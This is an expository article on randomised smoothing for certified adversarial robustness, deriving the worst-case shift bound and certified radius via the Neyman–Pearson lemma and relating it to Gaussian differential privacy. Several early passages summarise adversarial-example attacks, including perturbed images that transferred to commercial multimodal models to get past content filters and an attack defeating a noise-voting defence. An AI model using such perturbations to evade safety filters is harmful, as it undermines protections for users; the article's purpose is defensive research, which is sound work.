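# Worst-case classification under Gaussian input noise and the certified robustness bounds that follow

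## The problem: what noisy answers reveal about small deliberate changes

Randomised smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. The user adds random noise to the input many times, counts how often the classifier gives each answer, and uses the counts to calculate how far an adversary could move the input before the most frequent answer changes. The calculation relies on one inequality about Gaussian distributions. The inequality holds regardless of the classifier's internal design, so the method works on large neural networks that most other proof methods cannot handle.

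The usual setting is image classification, where a classifier takes a picture as a list of pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that neural networks labelled correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, usually one too slight for a person to notice, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by moving each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They explained that thousands of tiny changes, each in the direction set by the model's weights, add up to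 a large change in its output, and that this sum grows with the number of pixels.

Random changes do much less damage than deliberate ones. Szegedy and colleagues added enough Gaussian noise to handwritten digits to make them hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth that size brought accuracy to zero. They described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" of the space of images. Random sampling around a picture rarely hits these pockets, so it isn't obvious that sampling could rule them out. Randomised smoothing does this for a second classifier rather than the original. The second classifier takes a vote among the first one's answers on noisy copies of the input.

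Recent models can still be misled this way. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques about a decade old to compute small image changes on publicly available models. The altered images also misled commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get past content filters, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and the task.

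### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Designers usually measure a defence's robustness by attacking their own classifier with the strongest methods they know and reporting the share of pictures on which every attack failed. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this share is only an upper bound on the true robustness, because there may be a stronger attack that nobody has tried.

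In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. An attacker normally follows the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the classifier's error fastest. Seven of the nine defences seemed strong because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless. The researchers got around this and defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. They also noted that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does.

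One defence from this period closely resembled randomised smoothing. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, sampled random points from a small cube around the picture, ran the classifier on each, and returned the majority label. They had noticed that adversarial examples sit close to the boundary of the wrong class. For example, the classifier still assigned the label 0 to most of 10,000 random points around altered images of a handwritten 0. The best attacks of the day, which succeeded every time against an ordinary network, succeeded against this defence less than 20% of the time on handwritten digits and less than 7% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

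He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, then designed an attack specifically against this vote. They searched for one small change that would fool the classifier on both the original picture and nineteen copies, each shifted in a random direction. On samples of 100 pictures from each dataset, the attack reduced the voting defence's accuracy to 1% for digits and 5% for CIFAR-10.

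Voting over noisy copies was still a sound idea, but Cao and Gong did not state how large a change the vote can withstand. A certificate does this by giving a distance around a particular input within which no change alters the answer, including changes from attacks nobody has invented yet. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, stress that the answer may be wrong and that the input may have been tampered with before it was certified.

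### Inputs, distances and noise

A picture with d pixel values is a point in a d-dimensional space, the *input space*. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528. The *decision region* of a class is the set of points in this space that the classifier assigns to that class. An attack succeeds when it moves a picture from one decision region into another.

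The adversary's change, or *perturbation*, is a vector δ. Its size ‖δ‖ is its Euclidean (ℓ2) length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving one pixel value by 0.3 and another by 0.4 gives a length of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 can move one value across its whole range, 100 values by about a tenth of the range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The changes that He and colleagues used to beat the vote on CIFAR-10 had an average length of roughly 0.25 on this scale.

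*Isotropic Gaussian noise* is a random vector ε whose coordinates are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the *noise level*. "Isotropic" means that the noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the component of ε along any direction in the input space is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

The total length of the noise grows with the number of coordinates, d, and is about σ√d. For a photograph with 150,528 values and σ = 0.5, that is about 194. The picture becomes very grainy, and the noise is hundreds of times longer than a perturbation of length 0.5. But along the direction the adversary has chosen, the noise and the perturbation are about the same size. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the large random change as drowning out the small deliberate one.

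The function Φ converts distances into probabilities, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts probabilities back into distances. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is at most t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1.28) is about 0.90 and Φ(−1.28) is about 0.10, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28. For noise of level σ, distances scale by σ, so at σ = 0.5 about 90% of noise values lie below 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64.

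### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The original classifier is the *base classifier*, f. It can be a neural network of any size, or anything else that returns a label for every input. The *smoothed classifier*, g, returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise disturbs the input:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

The *vote probability* p_A is the probability that f returns the top class A on a noisy copy of x, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up class B. Equivalently, p_A is the share of the noise cloud around x that falls inside the decision region of A.

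Every guarantee in this subject applies to g. The base classifier f keeps all its pockets, and f and g can disagree even at x itself. Suppose f returns A everywhere except in a tiny ball around x, where it returns B. Noisy copies of x practically never land in the ball, so g returns A at x and at every point near it, while f returns B at x. Someone who certifies g but then runs f once on the clean picture to save time gets no protection from the certificate, because it applies only to the vote, which requires many runs of f for each picture.

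In the example used from here on, the noise level is 0.5 and f returns class A on noisy copies of a picture x with probability 0.9, or about 900 times in 1,000. We treat the 0.9 as exact for now, although in practice one can only estimate it from samples.

### The question as an optimisation

An adversary replaces x with x + δ. The noise is now centered on x + δ, so the vote depends on how f labels points around x + δ, and nobody has measured that vote. What can we infer about it from the 0.9 measured at x?

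By itself it does not fix the new value. Let δ have length 0.5, which is one standard deviation of the noise, and suppose first that the decision region of A has a flat boundary running parallel to δ. Sliding the cloud along the boundary changes nothing, and the vote probability stays at 0.9. If instead the boundary lies at right angles to δ and the shift carries the cloud deeper into the region, the probability rises to Φ(1.28 + 1), about 0.99. Other regions that hold 90% of the original cloud lose votes under the same shift. Since a guarantee has to cover the least favourable of them, the central question becomes a minimisation:

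minimise P(f(x + δ + ε) = A) over all classifiers f for which P(f(x + ε) = A) = p.

Here x, δ, σ and p are fixed and the classifier varies. A classifier that reaches the minimum is a *worst-case classifier*. Only its decision region for A matters, so we can also treat the problem as choosing a region that contains a share p of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second.

For a small shift the minimum cannot be zero, because the two clouds overlap. When their centres are one standard deviation apart, a region that holds 90% of the first cloud must also hold some of the second. At ten standard deviations, which is a perturbation of length 5 in the running example, the clouds hardly overlap, so a region could hold 90% of the first and practically none of the second. The votes counted at x would then carry no information about x + δ. The worst-case classifier loses its majority at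 some distance between these two cases, and a certificate is possible up to that distance.

If the minimum is above one half, the other classes together hold less than half the vote at x + δ, so g returns A there for every f that fits the count, including the one in use. The threshold is one half because a class with more than half the vote has a majority, but other tasks use other thresholds. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses the same minimum to certify verdicts of "unsafe", where the smoothed score only has to stay above a threshold far below one half.

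### Why the question covers every classifier

Cohen and colleagues minimise over all classifiers, assuming nothing about f, because it is unclear which assumptions of good behaviour, if any, modern networks satisfy. Someone who knew the shape of a particular network's decision regions could usually prove a stronger bound, but nobody has reliable knowledge of that shape for a large network. At that time, methods that decide exactly whether a network has an adversarial example within a given distance had reached only networks of moderate size, with around 100,000 internal activations.

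Later measurements give little reason to assume that the regions a network assigns to each class are tidy. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise images and adjusted them until a network assigned them to a chosen class with at least 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with nearly 95% accuracy, the resulting images spread out in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available independent directions, while natural pictures of a single class spread over about 10 by the same measure. The researchers repeated the experiment with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and the set of images matching a string of gibberish was as high-dimensional as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom". These figures measure how widely a sample of images spreads, not the shape of the boundary near any given photograph. Still, a proof that relied on compact, smoothly bounded regions would rest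 on an assumption nobody has shown to be true.

Because the result assumes nothing about the classifier, the same calculation and proof apply to networks of any size or architecture. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the worst-case bound depends on the classifier only through its vote probability, so any two classifiers with the same vote probability at x get the same bound. The bound is conservative where the real f is better behaved than the worst-case classifier, because g then withstands larger changes than the certificate guarantees.

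### From heuristics to an exact answer

The first noise defences, including Cao and Gong's vote, came without proofs. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) proposed putting a layer of random noise inside the network. The idea was that most attacks need gradients, and noise would spoil them. Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker can handle this kind of randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

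The first guarantee came from research on privacy. A randomised computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record shifts the distribution of its outputs only slightly. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treated the picture as the database and its pixels as the records, and obtained the first certified defence that scaled to ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. Later that year, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved a stronger guarantee using Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Both guarantees were valid, but they certified shorter distances than the same votes justify.

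Earlier bounds had been loose, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues solved the minimisation exactly. They adapted the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to test one statistical hypothesis against another, and found that the worst-case classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. They also trained an ImageNet classifier. For 49% of test photographs, it gave the correct label and the resulting formula guaranteed that no perturbation shorter than 0.5 could change that label. They also proved that the vote probabilities alone cannot certify a larger distance than the formula gives.

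## Finding the worst decision region with the likelihood ratio

An example with four possible outcomes shows how to choose the region that has the least probability under the shifted distribution. The same rule solves the Gaussian case.

### Filling a quota as cheaply as possible

Suppose a noisy copy of the input always lands in one of four cells. The *likelihood ratio* of a cell is its probability under the shifted noise divided by its probability under the original noise.

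| Cell | Original probability | Shifted probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 3.60 |

Suppose the classifier returns A with probability 0.70 under the original noise. Its decision region for A could consist of cells 1, 3 and 4, in which case the shift raises this probability to 0.76. The region could also consist of cells 1 and 2, which hold the same original probability but only 0.34 after the shift.

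The ratio is the amount of shifted probability that comes with each unit of original probability. Every 0.01 of original probability in cell 1 adds 0.0025 of shifted probability, while every 0.01 in cell 4 adds 0.036. To make the vote for A as small as possible after the shift, the region for A should get its 70% of original probability from the cells with the lowest ratios, which are cells 1 and 2. Exchanging any part of them for the same amount of original probability from cells 3 or 4 would replace a ratio of at most 0.80 with one of at least 1.50, so no other region leaves A with fewer votes.

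If the quota is 80%, cells 1 and 2 supply 0.70 and half of cell 3 supplies the remaining 0.10. The shifted total is 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.49. This is the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods, starting with those that have the best value per kilogram. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* uses the same name for the worst case in certifying text, where the noise has separate outcomes like the cells above.

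### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The lemma extends the "cheapest first" rule to any two probability densities. Write X for a noisy copy of x, with density μ_X, and Y for a noisy copy of x + δ, with density μ_Y. Let h(z) be the probability that the classifier returns A at the point z. For an ordinary classifier h(z) is 0 or 1, and for one that answers partly at random it can lie in between. Choose a threshold t > 0, and let S be the set of points where μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) ≤ t. Then:

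If P(A on X) ≥ P(X in S), then P(A on Y) ≥ P(Y in S).

In words, a classifier that collects at least as much of the original cloud as S does must also collect at least as much of the shifted cloud. To prove it, Cohen and colleagues subtract one side from the other. Wherever the classifier returns A inside S, the two sides agree and cancel, which leaves

P(A on Y) − P(Y in S) = ∫ outside S of h·μ_Y − ∫ inside S of (1 − h)·μ_Y.

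The integral outside S is what the classifier collects beyond S, and the integral inside S is what it leaves behind. This is the step that uses the threshold. Outside S, μ_Y is greater than t·μ_X, and inside S it is at most t·μ_X. Replacing μ_Y by t·μ_X everywhere therefore cannot increase the amount collected and cannot reduce the amount left behind, so the difference is at least

t × [∫ outside S of h·μ_X − ∫ inside S of (1 − h)·μ_X] = t × [P(A on X) − P(X in S)].

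The last bracket is zero or more by assumption, which completes the proof.

In the four-cell example, S consists of cells 1 and 2 when t = 0.80, and its shifted probability is 0.34. The region made of cells 1, 3 and 4 has shifted probability 0.76. The difference of 0.42 is the 0.66 in cells 3 and 4 minus the 0.24 in cell 2.

Reversing every inequality gives the corresponding upper bound. If S is the set where the ratio is at least t, and a classifier returns some class on X at most as often as X falls in S, then it returns that class on Y at most as often as Y falls in S. Both versions need only a one-sided bound on the vote probability at x, such as knowing that it is at least p. This matters in practice because nobody can measure that probability exactly.

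### The worst classifier is the best detector

Neyman and Pearson studied a different problem, in which a statistician sees a single observation and must decide which of two distributions produced it. Here the observation is one noisy picture, and the statistician must decide whether the noise was centred on x or on x + δ. A false alarm means answering "shifted" when the centre was x, and a miss means answering "original" when the centre was x + δ. For a given false-alarm rate, the way to get the fewest misses is to answer "shifted" exactly where the likelihood ratio is high.

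Any classifier f becomes such a rule if the statistician answers "original" wherever f returns A. The false-alarm rate is then 1 − p, and the miss rate is the vote probability of A after the shift. The worst-case classifier minimises this probability, so it is also the best possible detector of the shift at that false-alarm rate. With a quota of 70% in the four-cell example, the best rule has a false-alarm rate of 30% and a miss rate of 34%.

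This is why a guarantee can hold without any knowledge of f. An adversary can lower the probability of class A only to the extent that a single noisy image reveals which noise distribution it came from. If the distributions are hard to tell apart, every classifier must assign class A a similar probability under each, whatever the shape of its decision regions.

### When many points share one ratio

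In the 80% example, the worst region includes half of cell 3. If the cell contains many points, the region can include any subset that holds half of the cell's probability. All the points have the same likelihood ratio, so every such subset gives an equally bad region. If the cell is a single indivisible outcome, only a randomised classifier can reach the minimum, by returning A there with probability one half.

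If a deterministic classifier must give each cell a single label and returns A at least 80% of the time, the lowest value it can reach is 0.64, by returning A on cells 1, 2 and 3. The lower bound of 0.49 is still valid for this classifier, but it is lower than necessary.

Gaussian noise removes this difficulty. The points that share a given ratio form a flat surface with no volume, so a noisy image lands on it with probability zero, and every quota has a threshold that meets it exactly. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* uses this for inputs that combine text with an image. The Gaussian noise on the image spreads each of the text's separate ratio values over a continuous range, so each quota has exactly one threshold.

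### The likelihood ratio of two Gaussian clouds

The density of Gaussian noise centred on x is proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖²/(2σ²)), and for the shifted cloud x + δ takes the place of x. Dividing the shifted density by the original one gives

exp((‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x − δ‖²)/(2σ²)).

The second squared length expands to ‖z − x‖² − 2δ·(z − x) + ‖δ‖², where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The term ‖z − x‖² cancels, and the likelihood ratio is

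exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which equals ‖δ‖s, where s is the distance from x to z measured in the direction of δ. Points with the same s therefore have the same ratio, and they form a hyperplane perpendicular to δ (a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions in a space of d dimensions). The ratio increases with s, so the points with a ratio of at most t are all the points on one side of such a hyperplane, which means the worst decision region is a half-space.

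In the running example, with σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.25, the ratio simplifies to exp(s − 0.125), which equals 1 on the plane halfway between the two centres. To fill a quota of 0.9, we start far behind x, where the ratio is close to zero, and extend the half-space forward until it contains 90% of the original cloud. Its boundary is then the plane s = 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64, where the ratio is about 1.67. The worst-case classifier returns A up to that plane and another class beyond it.

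The boundary is flat because both clouds have the same noise level. If their noise levels differed, part of the squared term would remain and the boundary would curve.

### The shift bound

Only the coordinate s is now left to consider. Under the original noise s is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Under the shifted noise its mean is ‖δ‖ and its standard deviation is still σ. The half-space s ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p) contains a share p of the original cloud, as required. A point of the shifted cloud falls in it when ‖δ‖ + σZ ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p), where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. Subtracting ‖δ‖ and dividing by σ gives the probability of this, and by the lemma no classifier with vote probability p at x can have a lower one at x + δ:

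P(f(x + δ + ε) = A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is the *shift bound*. In the running example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and ‖δ‖/σ is 0.5, so the vote probability after the shift is at least Φ(0.78), or about 0.78.

The upper counterpart follows from applying the same bound to everything outside a region. If f returns some class with probability p, it returns other classes with probability 1 − p, and after the shift these keep at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − ‖δ‖/σ). Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) and 1 − Φ(t) = Φ(−t), the class itself can rise to at most

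Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ).

For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the two bounds give these limits:

| Length of the perturbation | Lowest possible vote | Highest possible vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 0.24 | more than 0.999 |

The lowest possible vote drops below one half at a distance between 0.50 and 1.00, and that distance is the certified radius.

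Other regions lose less. Suppose the region for A is a slab centered on x, bounded by two planes perpendicular to δ, and again contains 90% of the original cloud. After a shift of 0.25 it still contains about 86%, compared with 78% for the half-space. Some points leave the slab through the plane in front of x, but others enter through the plane behind it. A half-space has no boundary behind x, so no points enter to offset the loss.

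The bound does not depend on the number of pixels. In every direction perpendicular to δ, the noise has the same distribution before and after the shift, so those directions don't help distinguish the original distribution from the shifted one. A CIFAR-10 image and a full-size photograph get the same bound if they have the same p, σ and ‖δ‖. Resolution can still affect p, because it influences how well the base classifier handles noise.

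### Which probabilities the bound covers

The bounds hold for any event that depends only on where the noisy input lands, so the probability need not be a vote. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applies them to an error rate. It replaces the full certificate with a check that takes little compute and approves or rejects each picture, and it limits how often the check approves a picture whose label an adversary has changed. To keep that rate at or below 5% under perturbations of length up to 0.14 with σ = 0.5, its method tunes the check on noisy copies of clean pictures to the stricter limit given by the shift bound, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or about 2.7%.

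The event must be a fixed set of points. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the classifier has low confidence, and count votes only among the rest. The reported vote is then a ratio of two probabilities, and the shift changes both.

Their simplest counterexample has a single coordinate and σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy value only if it is below −1, where the label is 0, or above 1, where the label is 1. With the noise centred on −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes. Putting 0.576 into the shift bound would guarantee label 0 at least 53% after a shift of 0.11, but its share can fall to 49%, which gives label 1 the majority.

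The bound does hold for the probability that a copy is both kept and labelled 0. That probability falls from 0.184 to 0.156, exactly the bound's limit, because the values below −1 form a half-space in one dimension. Khilji and colleagues also prove that the bound applies directly to the filtered vote whenever the set of kept inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set in this example is not convex because it consists of two separate tails.

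### The same curve in Gaussian differential privacy

In the same year that Cohen and colleagues derived the bound for classifiers, it also appeared in research on privacy. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe an attacker who sees the noisy output of a computation on a database, such as an average cholesterol level plus Gaussian noise, and tries to work out whether one person's record was included. This is a test between two distributions. Dong and colleagues summarise its difficulty with a *trade-off function*, which gives the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve at each false-alarm rate a. For two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1 and means a distance μ apart, the function is

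G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ).

A computation has μ-Gaussian differential privacy if detecting a change to one record is at least as hard as distinguishing these two Gaussians from a single draw. Setting a = 1 − p and μ = ‖δ‖/σ in the formula gives the shift bound. In the running example, an attacker who allows a 10% false-alarm rate misses at least 78% of the shifts.

The privacy interpretation also helps in judging the size of μ = ‖δ‖/σ. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3, an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%, so practically no privacy is left. With σ = 0.5, μ = 3 corresponds to a perturbation of length 1.5.

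The connection shows how much tighter the first privacy-based certificates could have been. The older definition of differential privacy requires that no event's probability after the change exceed c times its original probability plus a slack k. (Privacy researchers write c and k as e^ε and δ, letters that have other meanings here.) For μ = 0.5, the Gaussian noise satisfies this with c = 2.72 and k = 0.007. The classes other than A start with a combined vote of 0.1, so they end with at most 0.272 + 0.007, and A keeps at least 0.72, which is a valid bound but weaker than 0.78.

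Each pair of numbers describes a straight line that touches the trade-off curve from below. In the running example, the line that touches it at the right point has c = 1.67 and k = 0.05, and this pair recovers the full 0.78. Here c is the likelihood ratio at the boundary of the worst half-space. Dong and colleagues prove that the full set of such pairs contains the same information as the curve.

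### What later work takes from the connection

Privacy researchers had a well-developed theory of composition, which tracks how much several noisy computations on the same data reveal in total. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) rederived the certificate of Cohen and colleagues from the trade-off function, then used the theory of composition to certify classifiers that process the image more than once.

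Suppose a classifier takes two looks at an input, with independent Gaussian noise of levels σ₁ and σ₂. The original input and one perturbed by δ are then as hard to tell apart as two unit-variance Gaussians at distance μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²), where μ₁ = ‖δ‖/σ₁ and μ₂ = ‖δ‖/σ₂. This is Pythagoras' theorem with each look as a separate direction. Two looks at noise level 0.71 therefore give the same guarantee as one look at 0.5. The formula still holds when the classifier uses the first look to decide what to do in the second, so, as Lyu and colleagues point out, this adaptivity does not weaken the guarantee. Their classifier uses one noisy look to find the parts of the image that matter, masks the rest, then looks again with less noise. Against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount, it raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 percentage points over ordinary smoothing.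 *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the approach to image generators that start from pure noise and move towards the image in many guided steps.

Khilji and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to an adversary who chooses each new shift after seeing the results of earlier steps, as long as the total size of the shifts stays within a fixed limit whatever those results are. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends certification to an adversary who tampers with both the training data and the test picture.

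One of the training methods it analyses splits the training data into N parts and trains a separate model on each. Suppose there are 100 models, the adversary can alter 10 training examples, and A's vote probability p, taken over both the random choice of model and the noise, is 0.90. The altered examples can corrupt at most 10 models. In the worst case, all 10 had been voting for A, so p loses 0.10. The other 90 models supply the remaining 0.80, so A's share among them is 0.80/0.90, or 0.889. If the adversary also shifts the test picture by half a standard deviation of the noise, the shift bound guarantees that this share is still at least 0.764. Multiplying by 0.90, the fraction of models that are uncorrupted, gives a guaranteed vote of about 0.69 for A.

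Most combinations have no formula this simple. Gaussian steps combine easily because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is Gaussian, and sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) notes that, among guarantees based on trade-off functions, accurate bounds for fully adaptive sequences exist only in the Gaussian case. It proposes a Gaussian approximation for other cases, but the approximation underestimates how much the steps reveal when each step uses a random sample of the data at realistic sampling rates. A robustness certificate based on such an underestimate could overstate the classifier's robustness.

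*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* avoids the approximation by working with the collection of pairs (c, k). Standard privacy software can combine these pairs numerically for very different kinds of noise, and the result is still a valid bound. The paper's certificates for noisy training take a lot of computation because estimating the vote probability requires training many models.

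## Turning tail probabilities into a certified radius

The shift bound gives the lowest vote that A can have after a shift of a given length. To get a certificate, we look for the longest shift for which this lowest vote is still enough for A to win.

### The radius with two classes

If there are only two classes, A wins whenever it has more than half the vote. The shift bound guarantees it at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and Φ(t) is above one half exactly when t is positive. The smoothed classifier therefore still returns A as long as ‖δ‖/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(p_A). This gives the certified radius

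R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the running example, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. No perturbation shorter than R, in any direction, can change the answer. At exactly R, the worst-case vote is one half, a tie, so the guarantee does not include R itself.

The plane that bounds the worst half-space is at 0.64, as found earlier. A Gaussian cloud has half its probability on each side of any plane through its centre, so A loses its majority when the adversary moves the centre onto this plane. The certified radius is therefore the distance from x to the plane.

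The formula remains valid with more than two classes, because a class with probability above one half is still the most likely. It requires p_A to be above one half, since otherwise Φ⁻¹(p_A) is zero or negative. A lower bound on p_A can replace the exact value, so knowing only that p_A is at least 0.88 is enough to certify a radius of 0.59.

| Vote probability p_A | R/σ | R at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
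| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 1.86 |

The radius grows slowly once p_A is close to 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.9999 cuts the votes against A by a factor of 100 but lengthens the radius by only 60%. The radius has no upper limit, but it is infinite only if p_A = 1. As Cohen and colleagues point out, Gaussian noise has some probability of reaching every part of the input space, so p_A can equal 1 only if f returns A almost everywhere.

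### Using the runner-up's vote

When several classes share the votes against A, asking for a majority is stricter than necessary, because A only has to stay ahead of its closest rival. Suppose p_A is 0.7, the runner-up B has 0.2 and a third class C has 0.1. The adversary can try to take votes from A and give votes to B with the same shift, and the two halves of the shift bound limit both effects:

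- A keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
- B gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Since Φ is an increasing function, A is certain to stay ahead if Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general formula, which is the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Every class other than A starts with a vote of at most p_B, so the upper limit for B holds for all of them, and none can overtake A within this distance.

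In the example, the formula gives (σ/2)(0.52 + 0.84), or 0.68σ. If we knew only p_A, we would have to assume that one rival could hold all the remaining 0.3. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A reduces the formula back to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is 0.52σ here, so knowing how the other votes divide makes the radius 30% larger.

The worst case now consists of two half-spaces. A's decision region is everything up to the plane 0.52σ in front of x, B's is everything beyond the plane at 0.84σ, and C has the strip between them. A noise cloud centred midway between the planes, at 0.68σ, has equal probability in the two half-spaces, so A and B tie there with 43.7% of the vote each, and C has 12.6%.

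A class can be certified even without a majority. If A has 40% and six other classes have 10% each, the radius is 0.51σ, while the two-class formula certifies nothing. Cohen and colleagues found that, in the networks they tested, most votes outside the top class went to a single runner-up. They therefore set p_B to 1 − p_A in their experiments, which reduced the certified radius only slightly.

### Thresholds other than one half

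Some systems act on a vote long before it reaches a majority, and others require much more than a majority. If a decision holds as long as the vote probability is above a threshold τ, the same steps with τ in place of one half give

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

Suppose a filter blocks a picture whenever "unsafe" gets more than 10% of the vote, and "unsafe" gets 90% for a harmful picture at σ = 0.5. The certified radius is 0.5 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 1.28, twice the radius with a majority threshold. With an 80% threshold, it would be 0.22.

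Lowering the threshold shrinks the certified radius for harmless pictures. The upper half of the shift bound guarantees that a vote p starting below τ stays below it for any shift shorter than σ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − Φ⁻¹(p)). A harmless picture with a 1% vote for "unsafe" is therefore guaranteed to stay below the 10% threshold only for shifts shorter than 0.52. With a threshold of one half, its radius would be 1.16.

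The threshold formula also addresses a weakness that Cohen and colleagues mention. To save time, prediction without a certificate uses far fewer noisy copies than certification, and their procedure abstains if the top two classes are too close to separate. An adversary inside the certified radius cannot make B win, but may be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie that the procedure usually abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a distance within which A keeps a lead of a chosen size. With two classes, this means raising τ. In the running example, A is sure to keep at least 60% of the vote up to a distance of 0.51, and a bare majority up to 0.64.

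### Why these probabilities cannot certify a longer distance

Cohen and colleagues prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For every perturbation δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly these vote probabilities at x whose smoothed version does not return A at x + δ.

The proof constructs the classifier from the two half-spaces. Let s again be the distance from x measured in the direction of δ. The classifier returns A where s is at most σΦ⁻¹(p_A), returns B where s is at least −σΦ⁻¹(p_B), and divides the strip between these planes among the other classes in the shares they had at x. Its vote probabilities at x are then p_A and p_B. Because the regions are half-spaces, shifting the input by δ lowers A's probability to its lower limit and raises B's to its upper limit. These limits meet at ‖δ‖ = R, and beyond it B has more votes than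 A. If we know only p_A and p_B, we can't rule out that f is this classifier, so any certified radius larger than R would be wrong for some classifier consistent with those values.

The construction needs p_A + p_B ≤ 1, since otherwise the half-spaces overlap and f would have to return two labels at once. True vote probabilities always satisfy this because the probabilities of all classes sum to 1. Bounds on them may not, for example a lower bound of 0.85 on p_A and a separate upper bound of 0.20 on p_B. The general formula still gives a valid radius of 0.94σ for these bounds. But if A has at least 85% of the vote, B cannot have more than 15%, and replacing 0.20 with 0.15 raises the radius to 1.04σ.

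The argument works for a perturbation in any direction, so the perturbations one can certify from p_A and p_B alone form exactly a ball. Extending the certificate further in some directions than in others requires more information about f.

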